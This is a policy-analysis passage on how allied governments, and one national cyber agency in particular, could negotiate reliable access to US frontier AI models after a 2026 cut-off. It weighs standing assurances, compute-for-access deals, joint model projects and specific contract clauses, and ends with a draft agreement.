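G7 leaders ended their summit with a joint statement asking finance officials, regulators and security experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

Interior and security ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), committed them to work with industry on shared security priorities, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". They set no deadline or criteria and created no way to appeal a refusal. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new models before British government testers did, so an ally should ask for access within a set number of days instead of "timely" access.

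The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny. If they published an agreed list, allies could at least predict which models Washington was likely to restrict.

Britain already had more written agreements on AI than most allies. Its Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States includes commitments to develop frontier models together and share computing infrastructure, according to BritishAmerican Business' *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*. The two countries' testing institutes had agreed in 2024 to share access to models, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Britain also has memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. British users still lost access in June 2026. The Technology Prosperity Deal was also weak because it depended on progress in unrelated trade talks, so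 Washington could suspend it to punish Britain, according to Merchant's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (2026), written for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus after accepting American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. The country has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but the chips and much of the hardware expertise remain American.

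Limits on cooperation with China could hurt the cyber agency, because its fallback model, Kimi K3, is Chinese. The agency should insist on an express right to keep and run open models on its own machines. Some American companies would support treating locally run models differently from those under foreign control. In July 2026 the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, told US officials that tougher rules might suit models that a foreign adversary controls or operates remotely. It argued against applying those rules to public weights that a user hosts domestically, unless foreign control, remote access or exposure of data remains.

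Washington has its own reasons to offer better terms. The Commerce Department lifted the June controls but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the directive labelled allies as adversaries and encouraged them to treat the United States the same way, which works against the administration's aim of exporting American AI. Giambertoni's RAND study, *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (2026), calls European scepticism about dependence on the United States a legitimate response to an unequal relationship.

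### Advice to allies that want to buy access

Woodward and Rogoyski advise allies to seek standing assurances like those governments negotiate for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for restrictions, prior consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies. The United States would lose some freedom to act without explanation. The ally would have to pay for spare capacity, since Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend two independent suppliers and an open model. They would prefer the suppliers to be under different producing states, which in practice means one American and one Chinese. A cyber agency could hardly send details of its government's unrepaired flaws to a service in China, so it should rely on the open model for this purpose.

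Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. That gives allies good reason to want assurances after the loss of access in June 2026, although critics might call that episode an aberration because access came back within weeks and American developers need foreign revenue. The argument doesn't explain why Washington would grant those assurances.

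Merchant's plan for Australia is meant to supply that reason. Australia would seek a standalone deal with Washington exempting it from export controls on frontier models. There is a precedent in AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, under which Washington certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own and allowed licence-free defence trade. Australia would ask developers for the same models American customers get, without delay, including on classified systems. It would offer cloud companies favourable conditions for building data centres in exchange for commitments on capacity, continuity and prices.

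Australia would supply processed minerals such as gallium, about 98% of which China now produces, and host data centres for training American models, so that the United States values the relationship. Merchant rules out threatening to withhold any of this, because Washington values a close ally for its reliability. But if Washington knows that the gallium will keep coming, it loses little by suspending access. Merchant expects public commitments to make a suspension politically harder, but such commitments did not protect Britain's deal.

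A smaller ally could still follow the advice to become hard to replace at one task. Australia's AI safety institute receives A$7.5 million a year, compared with about A$132 million for Britain's, so Merchant would limit the Australian institute to national security evaluations that use intelligence about adversaries. The ally's cyber agency could specialise in testing how well models attack the industrial control software in the country's power grid.

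Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, proposes "compute for access". A government and a developer would sign a long-term framework built around data centres, which would cover the government's own use and set guarantees for companies in the country. Leicht expects foreign suppliers to raise prices, ration scarce computing power or, in the worst case, cut a country off. A country can protect itself against price rises by using software that works with several models, and against rationing by buying from data centres in several places. Leicht accepts that no importer can fully avoid the risk of a cut-off, but an ally could soften the effects by keeping secure machines for national security work and sharing a fallback developer, such as France's Mistral, with its neighbours.

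The ally would commit money, land and electricity, but a data centre on its own soil would not have protected its access in June. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers using Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the duty to comply fell on the developer. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) objects more broadly that the American plan treats the rest of the world as a market and offers allies few incentives. An ally that follows Leicht's advice should settle the access terms while it can still refuse the data centre.

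### Proposals to build a model together

An ally that helped pay for a model would have a stronger claim to use it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to share training costs. The computing clusters, which Belfield expected to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, would be in the United States under American security. The partnership could then send weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which would fine-tune the model and offer access to it there. Monitors would look for copying and dangerous fine-tuning, much as nuclear inspectors check that nobody diverts fuel from power stations.

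Allies would probably pay without getting a vote. Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the other members, because formal voting could cause gridlock or leave it outvoted. Members could always withdraw, but one that did so after paying for the cluster would leave its investment behind in America, so the threat to withdraw would weaken as the project advanced. Allies have more influence before they join, because the United States needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips.

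Belfield ranks a joint project above private and national ones for legitimacy and safety, but below a national project for security and last for feasibility. Feasibility is the main difficulty, because developers that can raise the money themselves have little reason to accept several governments as partners.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving allies some formal power in a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and half the data centres. Each founding member would hold encrypted parts of the weights, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches.

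Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need about 15 more percentage points from other members, and with nine founders, any four could block a major decision, however small their shares. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would demand checks on the others. But the allies would give up influence over daily operations, and these could include suspending a member's access.

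Splitting the weights would give allies only limited protection, because an ally with one part could not run the model alone. The kill switches, on the other hand, might give allies too much power. For example, if any of nine founders could stop the model alone, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful stop that year would be about 37%.

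Sharing the project could also spread the technology to more countries. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests limiting membership and requiring strong security, and adds that members would have less reason to build their own frontier models.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Popa-Fabre, Prud’homme and colleagues (2025) argue that mid-sized "bridge powers" could build frontier models together, without the United States or China. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the proposal, says that countries other than these two have substantial computing infrastructure and most of the world's top researchers.

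Leicht thinks such ambitions are likely to fail slowly. A government that has paid for a model may keep waiting for it to catch up, and may push its agencies to use it when better ones are available. Merchant cites an estimate of about $500 billion for frontier development. Pooling money would reduce the cost to each country, but even if the bridge powers raised that much, the cyber agency would need another model while they built theirs.

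### What the clauses can enforce

The agency needs two linked documents. A contract with the developer would cover the service, and an agreement between the governments would limit when Washington could interrupt it. Technology can enforce only part of either:

| Clause | What technology can enforce | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and permitted use | Who logs in, how much they use the model and which systems it can reach | What the ally does with a flaw report |
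| Grounds for restriction | Almost nothing | Whether Washington gives its real reason |
| Notice and consultation | A minimum running time for a sealed copy, but not for a hosted account | Whether Washington consults before deciding |
| Continuity | A fallback model on the ally's machines | The supply of new versions and chips |
| Audit | Tamper-evident logs and checks on approved machines | Whether anyone used other machines |
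| Incident reporting | Automatic alerts for agreed events | Reports of anything the alerts miss |
| Breach and exit | Closed accounts and withheld keys | Deletion of saved data and readable weights |

The permitted-use clause should list the systems that the agency may test, so that a filter can enforce it. Before the model connects to a server, the agency could prove that it controls the server by placing a verification code from the developer on it. This check wouldn't work for source code that an analyst pastes into a query, because the same source code may run in other countries.

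The grounds for restriction should be ones an outsider can check, such as a demonstrated fault in the model, theft of weights or logins, or misuse by the agency. The parties should expressly exclude trade disputes. If Washington cites a fault in the model, it should restrict comparable American users too. Washington will probably insist on a general exception for national security. The ally could accept one if one of its own cleared officials sees the evidence and the restriction expires after a fixed time.

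The length of notice should depend on the reason for the restriction. A stolen login justifies closing an account within minutes, but a restriction prompted by a change in American policy can usually wait for consultation.

For continuity, the agency needs a remedy that doesn't require proving the developer was at fault. Supply contracts commonly excuse a company when a government order stops it from performing, and Woodward and Rogoyski say the businesses affected in June had no contractual remedy. The developer could instead agree to pay a fixed sum after a long cut-off. Suppose a long cut-off has a 10% chance of happening each year and a replacement service would cost the agency $2 million. Covering that would cost the developer $200,000 a year on average, and it would probably raise its price by at least that much, so the agency would in effect be buying insurance. It would be fairer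 for Washington to pay, since it would have ordered the cut-off, but a mid-sized ally is unlikely to win that concession.

The agency should audit the developer as well. It could keep 100 programs, each with a known flaw, and regularly test how many of the flaws the model finds. If the model normally finds 80, chance alone would rarely take the score below 70, so a score of 60 would suggest that the service had got worse. The agency would need to replace the programs from time to time, in case the developer had trained the model on them.

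The agreement should set a deadline for a first, incomplete incident report, because a party that waits until it understands the problem may take weeks to report it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend protecting developers from liability when they disclose incidents. The ally's staff should have similar protection.

Penalties for a breach should begin with the person or function at fault, so that one analyst's misuse of the model doesn't leave the power grid undefended. When the agreement ends, the developer should delete the agency's source code, queries and fine-tuned model. The agency could not prove that no copies remained, so it would have to trust the developer.

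### The cyber agency's agreement

Neither the agency nor the defence ministry needs readable weights. The agency should keep to its split request for a restricted hosted account for most of its work and an open model as a backup. The defence ministry should receive its sealed copy once its site passes inspection.

Fear of a cut-off would not by itself justify a local copy. The agency's average yearly loss, in days of work, is

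p × d × (1 − f)

where p is the yearly chance of a cut-off, d is its length in days and f is the share of the work that the fallback can do. If p is 20%, the cut-off lasts 18 days as in June, and the open model can do half the work, the agency loses 1.8 days a year. If the cut-off lasts 180 days, it loses 18. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, much defensive work, such as sorting logs and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need a frontier model. The average does understate the harm if a cut-off comes during an attack. Even so, the main reason to pay for a secure site is that the ministry's queries can't leave its network.

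The main terms could read as follows:

1. **Access.** Fifty named analysts may use the developer's restricted cyber model. They will get each new version within 30 days of the first vetted American users.
2. **Use.** The analysts may find, test and repair flaws in systems on an agreed list. They may tell a vendor what it needs to know to make a repair. They may not attack other systems, train another model on the answers or pass on working attack code without consent.
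3. **Fine-tuning.** The developer will adapt a hosted version to the tax system's old programming language, retest its safeguards and give that version to nobody else without the agency's consent.
4. **Privacy.** The developer will delete queries after 30 days. Its staff may read them only to investigate an alert, and must tell the agency when they do. The agency will keep its own records for its courts, auditors and parliament.
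5. **Interruptions.** Washington may interrupt the service only on the published grounds. It may act at once in an emergency, but the interruption will end after seven days unless a second allied government confirms it. Washington will give 90 days' notice of any other restriction and consult the ally during that time.
6. **Fallback.** The agency may keep and run any lawfully obtained open model on its own machines. If an interruption lasts more than seven days, the developer will make a fixed payment towards a replacement.
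7. **Incidents.** Each party will report suspected theft, serious misuse or loss of control over the model within 24 hours, and send a fuller account within seven days.
8. **Sealed copy.** After a joint inspection, the ministry may run a released model that it can't read. Washington will renew a 180-day permission every month. Any two of Washington, the ally's testers and a third government may renew a separate three-day safety permission.
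9. **Ending.** Either government may leave with six months' notice. The agency will keep the flaw reports it has received, the developer will delete the agency's data, and inspectors will watch the ministry destroy its keys and drives.

Washington would probably resist the seven-day limit. The agency would do better to give up some of the 90 days' notice than to accept a limit long enough to allow another cut-off like June's.

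Several changes would lead to a different choice:

| If this changed | The better choice would be |
|---|---|
| The agency needed only one search, of code it could hand over | Output-only reports |
| Grid vendors forbade sending their code to the developer | A sealed copy for that work |
| The ministry's site failed inspection | An open model on the classified network |
| Washington refused any limit on interruptions | A shorter hosted contract, with more spending on the fallback |
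| Open models matched closed ones at finding and exploiting flaws | An open model for most work |
| Chips could resist tampering by a state that owned them | Sealed copies for more of the agency's work |

Full transfer would be reasonable only in unusual circumstances. If open models had caught up, neither a thief nor the ally would gain much from the weights. The case for transfer would be stronger if the governments expected a war to isolate the ally for longer than any lease they could agree on. The US government would then have to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of leaving the ally's networks poorly defended.
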